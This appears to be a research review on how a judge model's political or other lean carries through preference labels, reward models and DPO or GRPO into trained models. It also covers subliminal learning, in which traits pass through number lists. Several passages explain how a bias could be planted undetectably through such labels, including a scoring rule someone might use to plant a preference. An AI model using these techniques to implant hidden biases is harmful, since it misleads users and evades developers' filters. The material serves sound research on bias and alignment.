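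The training used 500 OpinionQA questions on which the parties' answers differed most. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. Simulated Democrats preferred the answer whose option was most popular among real Democrats and rejected the one whose option was least popular. Simulated Republicans did the same with Republican opinion. With 50 users per question, each copy of the model was trained on up to 25,000 preference pairs, using DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

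The twins then answered 160 other questions with large gaps between the parties. The Qwen2.5-1.5B twins gave different answers on 40.9% of them, the GPT-OSS-20B twins on 20.6% and the Mistral-7B twins on 12.1%. These are averages over five runs, each started from scratch.

Twins can also disagree by chance, so the researchers measured the direction of the difference. They scored each chosen option by the share of Democrats who picked it minus the share of Republicans who did, then subtracted the Republican-trained twin's score from the Democratic-trained twin's. The average difference was positive, as expected, in all five runs for all three models. By chance alone, any one model would show a positive difference in all five runs about 3% of the time.

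The political difference was real but modest. Figures that the researchers used to calibrate a simulation imply an average of about 0.02 to 0.05. Suppose 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans answer yes to a question, and the rest answer no. Twins that split along party lines would differ by 0.6 on that question. If every question were like this, an average of 0.045 would be equivalent to the twins splitting along party lines on about 7% of the questions, with no net difference on the others.

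Training strength greatly affected the results. With half as many passes through the data and a third of the learning rate, the same labels made the Qwen twins differ on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral twins on 3.8%. Stronger training multiplied Qwen's disagreements by about 13 but the political movement by only two to four, which suggests that many of the extra disagreements had no political direction. This comparison is rough because the movement figures come from a single run of each model.

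The twins could also differ on issues that were missing from their training. The researchers removed every training question in one area, such as economic policy and welfare, and tested the twins only on that area. Averaged over four areas, the Qwen twins differed on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% with another prompt format, and kept at least about two thirds of their political gap. The Mistral twins showed a stable political difference mainly on economic policy and welfare. The direction of the difference between the GPT-OSS twins varied with the area and the prompt. Some of these tests were small, and the one on foreign policy had only eight questions. Still, the results suggest that deleting a contentious topic from the preference data would not reliably protect a model's answers on it.

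### Shrinking the difference between the labels

Another experiment comes closest to showing the effect of a mild slant. Törnberg and colleagues used a smaller Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and replaced part of each twin's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The replacement feedback is the same on average for both twins, so each increase in the share replaced reduces the difference between their labels by a known amount.

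| Feedback from the whole population | Remaining difference between the twins' feedback | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 points | 31.9% |
| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 points | 3.8% |

The middle column starts at 80 because one twin's users were 90% Democrats and the other's 10%. The bottom row roughly shows how often twins disagree by chance. The political gap fell from 0.057 in the top row to 0.009 in the bottom row. It was slightly lower at a difference of 20 points, where the twins disagreed more often than expected by chance, but not in a clear political direction.

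Each row is a single run, so small differences between rows mean little. In a companion experiment, a run with the same settings as the top row gave 26.9% instead of 31.9%. More feedback with the same slant also increased the twins' disagreement in that experiment, from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 32.9% with 50.

The labels in these experiments may have been less partisan than 90/10 suggests, because two parties can answer a question very differently and still favour the same option. If 80% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans call something "very important", and no other option is as popular with either party, simulated users from both parties will prefer that answer.

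### From the label mixture to the model's lean

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, avoided this problem by keeping only the 200 OpinionQA questions on which the two parties' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They used half for training, in 25 rewordings each, and the other half only for testing. They also ran the experiment with groups divided by education and by religion.

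The experiment used 11 versions of the training data, in which the Democratic answer was the right one to give in 0% to 100% of examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. For DPO, every pair contained both parties' answers, and the percentage set how often the Democratic one was preferred. The 60% version is therefore what a judge with a 60–40 preference for Democratic answers would produce if its choices were otherwise random.

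Two scores describe the result. The agreement score counts the questions on which the model gives the Democrats' most common answer ($n_D$) and the Republicans' ($n_R$), and ignores any other answers:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

Here $p$ is the Democratic share of the training data. The amplification score is how much further the model is from an even split than its data:

$$\mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

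Suppose 60% of the labels favour the Democratic answer, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 76 questions, the Republican answer to 19 and some other answer to 5. Its agreement score is 76/95, or 0.80, and its amplification is 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

The researchers trained three base models along five paths. All five began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the base models almost always picked whichever option came first. Every stage before the last used balanced data. The table shows the amplification on party questions in percentage points, averaged over the eight mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding 50%. The highest possible average is 25.

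| Training path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Average on questions outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +13.8 | +14.6 | +16.8 | −0.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17.9 | +17.3 | +16.1 | −1.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +11.4 | +1.9 | +13.1 | −3.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +0.2 | +6.1 | +4.0 | −6.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +17.3 | +17.6 | +8.1 | −4.7 |

The models exaggerated the slant of their data on every training path when asked questions that the training covered. After SFT and DPO, the amplification was about two thirds of the maximum. It persisted when the researchers diluted the opinion data with general task data, which matters because political questions are usually a small part of a real training set. It also persisted in models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

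A model with a negative score can still lean toward one party. For example, a model that gives Democratic answers 85% of the time after training on 90% Democratic data scores −5. Averaged over all 11 mixtures, the training data were 27 points from an even split. The models were about 35 points from even on the questions covered in training and 19 to 26 points from even on the others, so the slant carried over to new questions, but more weakly.

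Some of the amplification comes from looking only at the model's most likely answer. If a model learns to give the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, it has copied a 60–40 mixture exactly, but its most likely answer is always Democratic, so its agreement score is 1. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on all five paths, most of all after SFT alone, though it remained positive overall. A chatbot that samples its answers from these probabilities would therefore show less amplification than one that always gives its most likely answer.

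### Why GRPO amplified least

The two paths that ended in GRPO had the weakest amplification. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO learns only from differences among the policy's own answers. DPO makes a model very confident, so a GRPO stage that follows it has few groups with different answers to learn from. DPO doesn't have this problem when it comes last, because its training pairs contain both answers whether or not the policy would have written them.

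The weak amplification in these runs should not reassure a developer who uses GRPO with a slanted judge. If the reward favours the Democratic answer 60% of the time, a policy gets the highest average reward by always giving that answer, and these runs had no KL penalty to discourage it. The weak amplification suggests that GRPO changed the policies slowly. A longer run, or a policy whose answers vary more, could amplify the slant further.

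In another version of the experiment, having the models write out their reasoning before answering had a larger effect. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote short examples of reasoning that led to each party's answer. The trained models still learned the slant but mostly stopped amplifying it. Their agreement stayed close to the mixture in the data, so 60% Democratic data produced a roughly 60% Democratic model.

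That could be good news, since many current models reason before they answer. But the examples were only 60 to 120 words long, and each justified an answer the researchers had already chosen. A model that reasons at length about both sides of a question might behave differently.

### Why balanced labels can leave a lean in place

Liu and colleagues tested whether an even-handed judge would bring a model that already leans left back to the centre. They first gave 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B different leans, from entirely Republican answers to almost entirely Democratic ones, and then trained each copy further on every mixture.

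More SFT on roughly balanced data brought every copy back to an even split, while DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started. The most Republican copy still leaned Republican when 60% of the DPO labels favoured the Democratic answer, and became roughly neutral only at 70%. With GRPO, it leaned Republican even when every reward favoured the Democratic answer.

The DPO result follows from the formula for the ideal policy. If a share $p$ of the labels favours the Democratic answer, then

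$$\frac{\pi(\text{Dem})}{\pi(\text{Rep})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{Dem})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{Rep})} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The reference model is the leaning copy. Balanced labels make the last factor equal to 1, so the ideal policy has exactly the same lean as the copy. If the copy begins by preferring the Republican answer by 10,000 to 1, then at the experiment's value of $\beta = 0.1$, about 72% of the labels must favour the Democratic answer to produce even odds. The starting odds are an assumption, but the result is close to the 70% found in the experiment. SFT has no reference model constraining it, and its ideal policy reproduces the mixture in the data.

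GRPO fails for a different reason. It can only reinforce answers the copy produces, so it can't move a copy that always gives the Republican answer toward the Democratic one.

An even-handed judge therefore does not remove a lean that came from pre-training or demonstrations. This supports the view that much of a model's lean comes from those earlier stages. It also fits the finding that OLMo 3's political stances kept the same direction through DPO, although the slant of its preference labels is unknown.

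A lean that preference training adds to a neutral model may be easier to override than one from an earlier stage. Liu and colleagues told the models to ignore their instructions and give the other party's answer. Models that were neutral after SFT and became Democratic in one further stage changed their answers on 39% of the questions they had answered the Democratic way. Models that had leaned Democratic since SFT changed 14%. But models that began Republican and became Democratic changed only 2%, so when a model acquired its lean does not by itself determine how easily a prompt can override it.

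Balanced labels can also teach a model to lean differently for different users. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on an even mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, with the user's party stated in each prompt. Afterwards, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, and Qwen did so on 3% to 4%, though each model had only one run. A judge that favours agreement with the user could have the same effect, and a test that leaves out the user's politics would not detect it.

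### A small majority passing through a reward model

None of these experiments trained a reward model, so they don't show what happens to a mild slant when a reward model is trained on the labels and then used to train the policy. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained reward models on labels that favoured one side 100%, 75% or 55% of the time. Their questions were about cultural values rather than politics, and each described an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open.

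The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 to earn high scores from each reward model, with KL penalties ranging from $\beta = 0.2$ to $\beta = 0.001$. They repeated the experiment for both sides of six cultural dimensions, so a policy unaffected by its labels would choose the favoured side 50% of the time on average. The table gives the results on questions outside the training data. The reward-model column averages the researchers' figures for each dimension.

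| Labels favouring one side | Reward model scores that side higher | Policy chooses that side, strongest penalty | Policy chooses that side, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 97% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | about 96% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | about 66% | 47% | 70% |

Labels that favoured one side 75% of the time had almost the same effect as labels that always did. The dissenting labels fell on random questions, while the favoured answers all shared some feature, such as respect for individual choice. The reward model learned to score that feature higher on nearly every question.

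With a 55% majority, the reward model scored the majority's side higher on about two thirds of the questions. Under the weakest penalty, the policy chose that side 70% of the time, about as often as if it had always picked the higher-scoring answer. So the reward model had exaggerated the slant before policy training began.

The 70% figure is not an upper limit. For a 55–45 preference, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20, but the typical gap in these reward models was 0.01 or less. Each model had learned from about 230 comparisons in six or seven updates, which was probably too little training to reach the best fit. Even under the strongest penalty, a gap of 0.20 would in theory move an evenly split policy to choosing the favoured side 73% of the time.

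The weakest penalty is unrealistic because, in the unanimous version, a third of the open-ended answers from policies trained with it were invalid. Under strong penalties, the policies mostly stayed on the side the original model had preferred, much as the leaning models did after balanced DPO.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to limit this exaggeration. The developer chooses a target share $q$ for one perspective, and training adds a second penalty for departing from the target. Suppose all left-leaning answers to a question earn $\Delta$ more reward than all right-leaning ones. As the usual KL penalty weakens, the ideal policy approaches

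$$\frac{\pi(\text{left})}{\pi(\text{right})} = \frac{q}{1-q}\, e^{\eta \Delta}$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means a stricter target. With an even target, $\eta = 1$ and the 0.20 gap of a 55–45 judge, the policy gives the left-leaning answer 55% of the time. Without the second penalty, it would approach 100%.

In practice, another judge has to place the policy's answers on a scale between the two perspectives, so errors about where the centre lies matter here, as they do with anchor texts. The researchers have tried the method in only two settings, both about cultural values.

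### What a 55–45 judge would do

In the theoretical calculation, a judge that picks the left-leaning response in 55% of matched pairs leads to an ideal policy that writes that response 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. The experiments suggest a smaller effect, though it may still be noticeable. Intensive training on directly opposed answers could plausibly produce a policy that favours the left on around 70% of similar questions, while light training might produce no measurable lean.

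A mild slant may have more effect than its size suggests. On new questions, Liu and colleagues' models changed most as the Democratic share of the data rose from 30% to 70%, and changed little outside that range. A shift from 50% to 55% falls within that range, though the researchers tested no mixture between 50% and 60%.

The effect could still be hard to detect. A judge with a 55–45 preference for the left and one with the same preference for the right differ by only 10 points. In the pooling experiment, feedback that differed by 20 points produced no clear political gap between the twins. That was a single run with a very small model, but it suggests that comparing two mildly slanted judges would take many runs or a larger set of test questions.

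The effect would usually be even weaker with real preference data, because the two responses in a pair tend to take similar positions, which they did not in these experiments.

The average could also hide a much stronger slant on particular issues. In most of these experiments, the slant was about the same on every question. Suppose instead that a judge always picks the left-leaning response on a tenth of the topics and is even-handed on the rest. Its labels would also lean 55–45 overall, but a policy trained on them could become very one-sided on those topics while its average lean barely changed. Real judges may well behave like this, since the lean of existing reward models varies widely by topic.

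### From survey answers to open-ended writing

The twin and mixture experiments measured a model's political lean by which option it chose. Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want an explanation, a summary or a draft, and these may not shift by the same amount as survey answers.

Dierking and colleagues compared a model's multiple-choice answers with its free-form writing. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions in which one side was always correct, until it chose that side on essentially every new question. They then removed the options and asked the model to answer in its own words. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, these answers averaged 6.09. The training had clearly shifted the writing, but only about 70% of the way from balanced to the extreme.

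The difference was greater when the researchers told the model to take the opposite side. In multiple choice, it almost always ignored the instruction. When it wrote in its own words, it still argued mildly for the requested side, averaging 4.89 at one late stage of training on a scale where 7 means full compliance. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice results would have concluded that the model could no longer present the other view.

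The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with political survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. The original model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of them. Models trained towards either group gave that group's answer 93% of the time on average. This version of the experiment scored only multiple-choice answers, so it is unknown whether political writing would shift as much.

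Barmettler's Swiss referendum results suggest one reason why a model's survey answers and decisions can differ. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Their tendency to reject change affected their votes more than any preference for left or right. If a slanted judge moved such a model slightly to the left on a questionnaire, its votes might not change.

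A survey can also miss a lean that would be obvious in an essay. A model that can only choose an answer such as "somewhat agree" can't put one side's arguments first or attach caveats only to the other's. It can't learn those habits from labels on survey answers, but a judge that compares whole essays could reward them. Rozado combined orientation tests with measures of longer text partly because studies had relied too heavily on the tests.

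The reweighting experiment by Gaebler and colleagues is the clearest evidence that a political reward changes a model's open-ended writing. Models answered questions in their own words on 25 American political topics, with left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wording of the questions. Another model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would receive each answer more favourably. The answers shifted to the right, while the models' harmfulness changed little. But the researchers deliberately rewarded political argument, whereas an ordinary judge's political lean would usually compete with accuracy, clarity and other qualities of a good answer.

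## Whether a lean can pass through labels on text that is not about politics

A developer who is worried about a judge's political lean could remove every political prompt from the preference data and use the judge only for tasks such as coding, cooking and arithmetic. That would be enough if the lean could pass only through political text, but the policy might still pick it up if the lean could also pass through labels on recipes or lists of numbers.

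Two studies have tested whether an AI judge can pass on a preference through its labels on lists of numbers, using a favourite animal instead of a political lean. Both found that the preference can reach the model trained on those labels, though the effects are uneven and often tiny.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that one language model can pick up another's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained to imitate the numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could pass the same way. Cloud and colleagues report that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. Even then, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from a prompt.

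A likely explanation is that a model uses the same weights (the values it learned in training) for everything it writes. A prompt about owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. Learning to produce those numbers shifts the student's weights, which also makes "owl" a little more likely. In a model with different weights, the same numbers may have no connection to owls.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to a model's weights makes subliminal learning stronger. This suggests that the connections arise by accident in the weights and do not depend on meaning. If so, a filter that looks for political content would find nothing to remove.

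In these experiments, the student copies text the teacher wrote. A judge has less influence because the policy writes all the text and the judge only ranks or scores it.

### Ranking lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings alone can pass on a lean. They used one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the policy and another as the judge. The policy was not told to like any animal. It wrote five lists for each prompt, such as a request to continue "796, 689, 494" with up to ten more numbers.

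The judge read each list twice, once with a neutral system prompt and once with a prompt that began "You love cats" (or lions, or pandas). The score of a list $c$ was the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$\Delta s(c) = \log P(c \mid \text{cat prompt}) - \log P(c \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

Suppose one list has a log-probability of −52.1 with the cat prompt and −52.6 with the neutral one, so its score is +0.5. A second list has log-probabilities of −48.3 and −48.0, so its score is −0.3. The rule ranks the first list higher, although the second is more probable under both prompts. The score measures only how much the cat prompt changes a list's log-probability, regardless of how good or typical the list is.

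For each prompt, the highest-scoring of the five lists became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. The researchers then trained the policy in three ways. The normal run used the labels unchanged. The swapped run reversed them, as if the judge had the opposite preferences. The control run used a judge given only the neutral prompt, and the most probable list became the preferred response.

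They then asked each model, in many different wordings, to choose its favourite animal from a list of five, and averaged the probability it gave to the judge's animal. The table shows the gap in this average between the normal and swapped runs, apparently in percentage points. In the second round, the first-round models wrote new lists, and the judge ranked those.

| Judge's animal | SFT, first round | SFT, second round | DPO, first round | DPO, second round |
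|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | 2.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

All the gaps are in the judge's direction. DPO had a much larger effect than SFT for cats and lions, perhaps because it learns from the rejected list as well as the preferred one. For pandas, the effect was small with either method. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the signal may be clearer for animals the judge favoured before any prompt, but they leave the cause open.

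The paper's abstract describes the effect as growing stronger over repeated rounds, which is true of SFT but not of DPO, where the gap shrank for all three animals.

The gap between the normal and swapped runs compares two judges with opposite tastes, so it is larger than the effect of one biased judge compared with a neutral one. Against the control, DPO on labels from a cat-loving judge raised the preference for cats by 5.5 points. Imitating lists from a cat-loving teacher, as in the original experiment, raised it by 6.5. The labels had a larger effect than the lists for lions (9.5 points against 1.4) and a smaller one for pandas (0.3 against 4.6). Training on a single choice per prompt can have an effect comparable to training on the teacher's text, at least for some animals.

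The scoring rule is the main reason not to apply these figures to ordinary training. It needs the judge's probabilities for every token, and it subtracts a neutral judge's scores, which removes nearly everything except the bias. A developer who wanted useful labels would not use this rule, though someone might use it to plant a preference in a model.

Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more realistic judge, which saw two lists and answered with the letter of the one that better matched its "inner preferences". The system prompt gave the judge its bias, and DPO followed as before. If the labels had worked as intended, the normal model would have given the judge's animal a higher probability than the swapped model did on well over half of the questions. It did so on 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas.

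These results point in the opposite direction from the one expected, but they are not good evidence of a reversed effect, because if a model happens to drift away from cats during training, the drift will appear in nearly every wording of the question. A judge that had both the prompt and a preference acquired through earlier training did better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%) but not for cats (2%). The version closest to normal practice therefore showed no reliable transfer.

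### Scoring invented words and numbers

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the subtraction and used GRPO, so the policy learned from the judge's full score. They trained two small policies, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, to write lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the policy with a preference for one of two animals, which came from a system prompt in some runs and from fine-tuning in others. Its score was the log-probability it gave to the list. Lists that contained either animal's name or otherwise broke the format got the lowest score in their group.

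Each experiment was a pair of runs with the same starting weights and prompts but judges that loved different animals, such as sloths and lemurs. The researchers measured how much more probable "sloth" was than "lemur" in 40 sentences about the model's preferences. If $B$ is the average difference in log-probability, their measure of transfer is half the difference between the changes in the two runs:

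$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\big)$$

In the first eight pairs with Llama and number lists, $B$ fell by 0.59 on average with the sloth judge and by 0.77 with the lemur judge. Comparing the two runs gives $S = +0.09$, a shift towards each judge's own animal. Without the second run, a researcher would conclude that a sloth-loving judge had turned the policy against sloths.

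The researchers tested every combination of two policies, two ways of creating the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, 48 in all. They excluded two because the policy broke the format too often at the start. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is likely to be a false alarm. Another narrowly missed that threshold. All 18 shifts were towards the judge's animal, and six involved lists containing only numbers.

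The shifts were small. The average $S$ across the 18 combinations was 0.035, so the ratio between the two animals' probabilities was about 1.07 times as high in one run as in the other. If the two names were equally likely in one run, the favoured one would have about 51.7% of their combined probability in the other.

The effect mostly disappeared in sampled answers. Only two of the 12 combinations sampled showed a noticeable shift towards the judge's animal, with the paired policies differing by about 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points in how often they chose it. Neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and a third combination shifted the other way.

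Chance differences between runs were large by comparison. Kim and Choi found that a single pair of runs is almost uninformative, so they trained between 8 and 28 pairs for each combination. This is another reason for caution about the number-ranking study, because its error margins match those expected from sampling 50 questions and do not appear to include variation between training runs.

### Four stages, from a judge's scores to a policy's answers

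Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail. The example of the Llama policy with number lists, a sloth judge and a lemur judge shows how the stages connect.

At the first stage, called emission, the judge's preference has to affect its scores. Each animal prompt changes how much the judge favours large numbers. The scores of a sloth judge and a lemur judge differed about 11% more than those of two judges given the same animal in differently worded prompts.

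Next comes absorption. The lists that the sloth judge favours have to be ones that happen to push this particular policy towards sloths. For the first training step, the expected change is roughly

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_i d(c_i)\, k(c_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d(c)$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for list $c$. The term $k(c)$ measures how much raising the probability of that list also raises the probability of "sloth" relative to "lemur". If $d$ and $k$ are unrelated, the pushes from different lists tend to cancel. In this example the correlation between $d$ and $k$ was 0.22, so on average the pushes added up.

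In the third stage, transfer, these pushes build up over 80 training steps while the policy and its lists keep changing. $S$ reached 0.06 over 16 pairs of runs and was positive in 14 of them.

This example failed at the last stage, behaviour. The 40 test sentences were used to measure the animal's name in a fixed position, but a direct answer usually begins with the capitalized word "Sloth". The policy had not become more likely to write the capitalized form, and its sampled choices barely changed. In another combination, warblers against slugs, the total shift was smaller but included the capitalized word, and the sampled choices changed slightly.

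To check that the judges' preferences caused the shift, the researchers gave both policies the average of the two judges' scores. Over eight pairs of runs, $S$ fell from 0.089 to 0.004, although the policies changed about as much overall as before. The difference between the judges had made up only a few percent of the variation in the scores. Replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks made no clear difference. As with openly political answers, a weak preference can affect GRPO if it changes which answers rank higher.

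### The preference or just the word?

A judge with the prompt "You love sloths" differs from one with the prompt "You love lemurs" in both its preference and the animal name in its prompt. Kim and Choi tried to separate the two, and much of the effect seems to come from the name.

In six combinations, the judge's prompt used "You hate" in place of "You love". In three of these, the policy still moved towards the animal named in the prompt. A neutral statement that the judge had read about the animal was enough to cause this shift in two combinations.

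In a control, both judges then received the same words with only the preference reversed. One liked sloths and disliked lemurs, and the other liked lemurs and disliked sloths. The difference between the judges' scores, relative to the normal variation between prompts, fell to a fifth or less of its previous size. Across two combinations, the policies still moved slightly in the expected direction, but this could be due to chance. With fine-tuned judges, the same kind of control removed the shift towards the judge's preferred animal in all three combinations tested.

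Two real judges with different political leans resemble the matched pair more than the original pair. Both were trained on text about taxes, abortion and immigration, and neither has "conservatism" in its prompt. They differ in what they favour, and the evidence is weakest for that kind of difference. It may be stronger for a judge whose developer gives it a political persona, since the persona would put political words in the prompt.

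### Does it work between different models?

Kim and Choi also replaced the judge with a model from the other family, so that Qwen scored Llama's lists and Llama scored Qwen's. None of the 46 combinations met their standard for transfer. The average effect was 0.002 (confidence interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 when the judge was a copy of the policy, so an effect up to about a third as large is still possible. None of the 16 tests with larger judges of 8 billion parameters met the standard either, including tests where judge and policy came from the same family.

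The other judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but this preference led them to favour different lists, which did not push the policy in the same direction. Spelling was a partial exception, because with invented words every judge tended to favour strings that shared letters with its animal's name, which could push the policy slightly in the expected direction.

These results suggest that this route poses less risk to the many developers who use a larger judge from another model family. It is a more realistic concern when a model judges its own responses, as Claude does in Anthropic's character training and as the three models did in the reweighting experiment by Gaebler and colleagues. However, those judges assessed responses against written criteria, whereas number lists give a judge little of substance to assess.

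A preference may also pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through number lists, because ordinary text is full of associations that most models share. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent between copies of the same model, but that recent work has found transfer across models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

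*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes logit-linear selection, a method that passes on a bias by choosing pairs from an existing, ordinary preference dataset. The biased model writes none of the text. This is closer to real training than ranking numbers is, but it still relies on deliberately selecting pairs that agree with a model prompted to have the bias.

### From animals to rudeness

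Kim and Choi's last experiment moved towards traits that matter more in a chatbot. It compared judges that had a preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive with judges that had a preference for being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies again wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment covered 12 combinations, with 40 pairs of runs in each.

At the end of training, six of the 12 combinations showed a clear shift in how the policy described its own manner, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. The largest shift was towards harshness, in Qwen with invented words. In three combinations, all with Qwen, the shift also changed how often the policy would choose each description, by up to one percentage point.

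A judge that favoured rudeness moved Qwen towards rudeness when the text was invented words, but the same kind of judge moved it towards politeness when the text was numbers. If political lean can reverse in the same way, a left-leaning judge could push a model to the right through its labels on unrelated text, depending on the text and the model. The judge's politics would then cause a shift that doesn't copy them, and the shifts from different kinds of text might partly cancel.

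The tests measured how the policy described itself, but not whether it was ruder to users. A model that describes itself as harsh may not treat users harshly, just as its answers to a political survey may not match how it writes an essay.

### Partisan teachers and school mathematics

The closest evidence on politics comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained models on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. In a further experiment, they used some of those models as teachers, pairing one that leaned Democratic with one that leaned Republican. They repeated the test with teachers that leaned towards groups with different education or religion.

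The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests: WinoGrande (common-sense reasoning), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Three smaller models, the students, learned to reproduce the answers. The researchers then gave the students the opinion questions and compared students of opposite teachers. The table shows the gap between them in agreement with the first group of each pair, in percentage points, averaged over party, education and religion.

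| Model | Gap on questions the teachers had trained on | Gap on other opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B student | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B student | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B student | 5.6 | 3.8 |

On the questions the teachers had trained on, the students picked up between 2% and 9% of the teachers' gap, a difference of about one to six answers on a set of 100 questions. The students' gaps are small, but each is an average over 45 pairs of students, and they remained positive when broken down by test, student model, demographic divide or the teacher's training method.

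Two of the students came from different model families than their teachers, which is surprising if subliminal learning requires a shared base model. The students may have learned a habit of choosing certain option numbers instead of an opinion. WinoGrande and the opinion questions both had numbered options, and on WinoGrande the teachers ranged from choosing option 1 on 13% of the questions to choosing it on 95%. For religion, the first group's usual answer had the higher number on 67% of the questions the teachers had trained on, so a student that had only learned to avoid option 1 would appear to have moved towards that group.

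Numbering cannot easily explain the results of the other two tests. MMLU uses letters, and the teachers chose each letter about equally often, while GSM8K has no options. GSM8K is the cleaner test of whether a lean can pass through unrelated text, because MMLU includes subjects such as government and moral disputes. The students showed a positive average gap on GSM8K too.

This is good evidence that a partisan teacher can shift a student slightly through answers to non-political questions, but it does not show that a partisan judge can do the same through preference labels. A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains many small choices of wording that a student can copy, whereas a label records a single choice between two responses the policy has already written.

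Research on subliminal learning has also begun to include political figures. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) uses five standard targets: Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin, Catholicism, the UK and New York City. Phantom transfer is a variant of subliminal learning in which the student again learns from a teacher's text. A bias about Reagan is much narrower than a conservative outlook on taxes, crime and abortion.

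### Human labels on neutral conversations

One small study, posted on an online forum, both used preference labels and measured opinions. The labels came from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico who had rated chatbot responses for PRISM. The study kept only conversations that PRISM classed as not about values or controversial subjects, which left about 600 pairs per country. It then used DPO on these pairs to train four versions of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

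If national attitudes had passed through the labels, each version should have matched opinion in its own country better than the other versions did, but there was no such pattern. All four versions were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean and Mexican opinion, and the British version matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean version did.

This null result is only weak evidence against such transfer. The model and datasets were very small, and the study compared countries rather than political sides. Most importantly, the labels came from people, and human labels should not produce subliminal learning if it depends on accidental connections in weights that the judge and the policy share. The study would have been more likely to detect an ordinary connection between attitudes and style, such as people with certain views also preferring shorter or more formal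 answers.

### The untested steps from animals to ideology

The most obvious gap is that a favourite animal comes down to the probability of one word, whereas a political lean is a pattern across many issues. According to Nature Asia's summary of the published version of the original subliminal learning paper, the researchers consider their traits simplistic and want research on more complex ones.

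However, a lean may be simpler for a language model than it seems. Törnberg and colleagues found that partisan feedback could change answers on issues missing from the training data, so political opinions seem to move together to some extent. A small change of the right kind might then shift many answers at once. Nobody has tested whether a judge's scores on unrelated text can cause such a change.

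The lean also has a different origin. In both animal studies, the researchers gave the judge its preference through a prompt or fine-tuning, whereas a commercial judge's politics come from its whole training. No experiment has checked whether a lean of that kind affects how a judge scores a recipe or a sorting algorithm. This would be the natural first test because it requires no training. If left-leaning and right-leaning judges rank non-political responses the same way, a policy has no lean to learn from those labels.

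The way judges give their verdicts is a third untested step. Transfer appeared when the researchers read the judge's probabilities for each list. When the judge had to pick a response, as most judges do, the results were weak or in the wrong direction. Asking the judge about accuracy and clarity instead of "inner preferences" would presumably make an irrelevant trait even less likely to affect its verdict.

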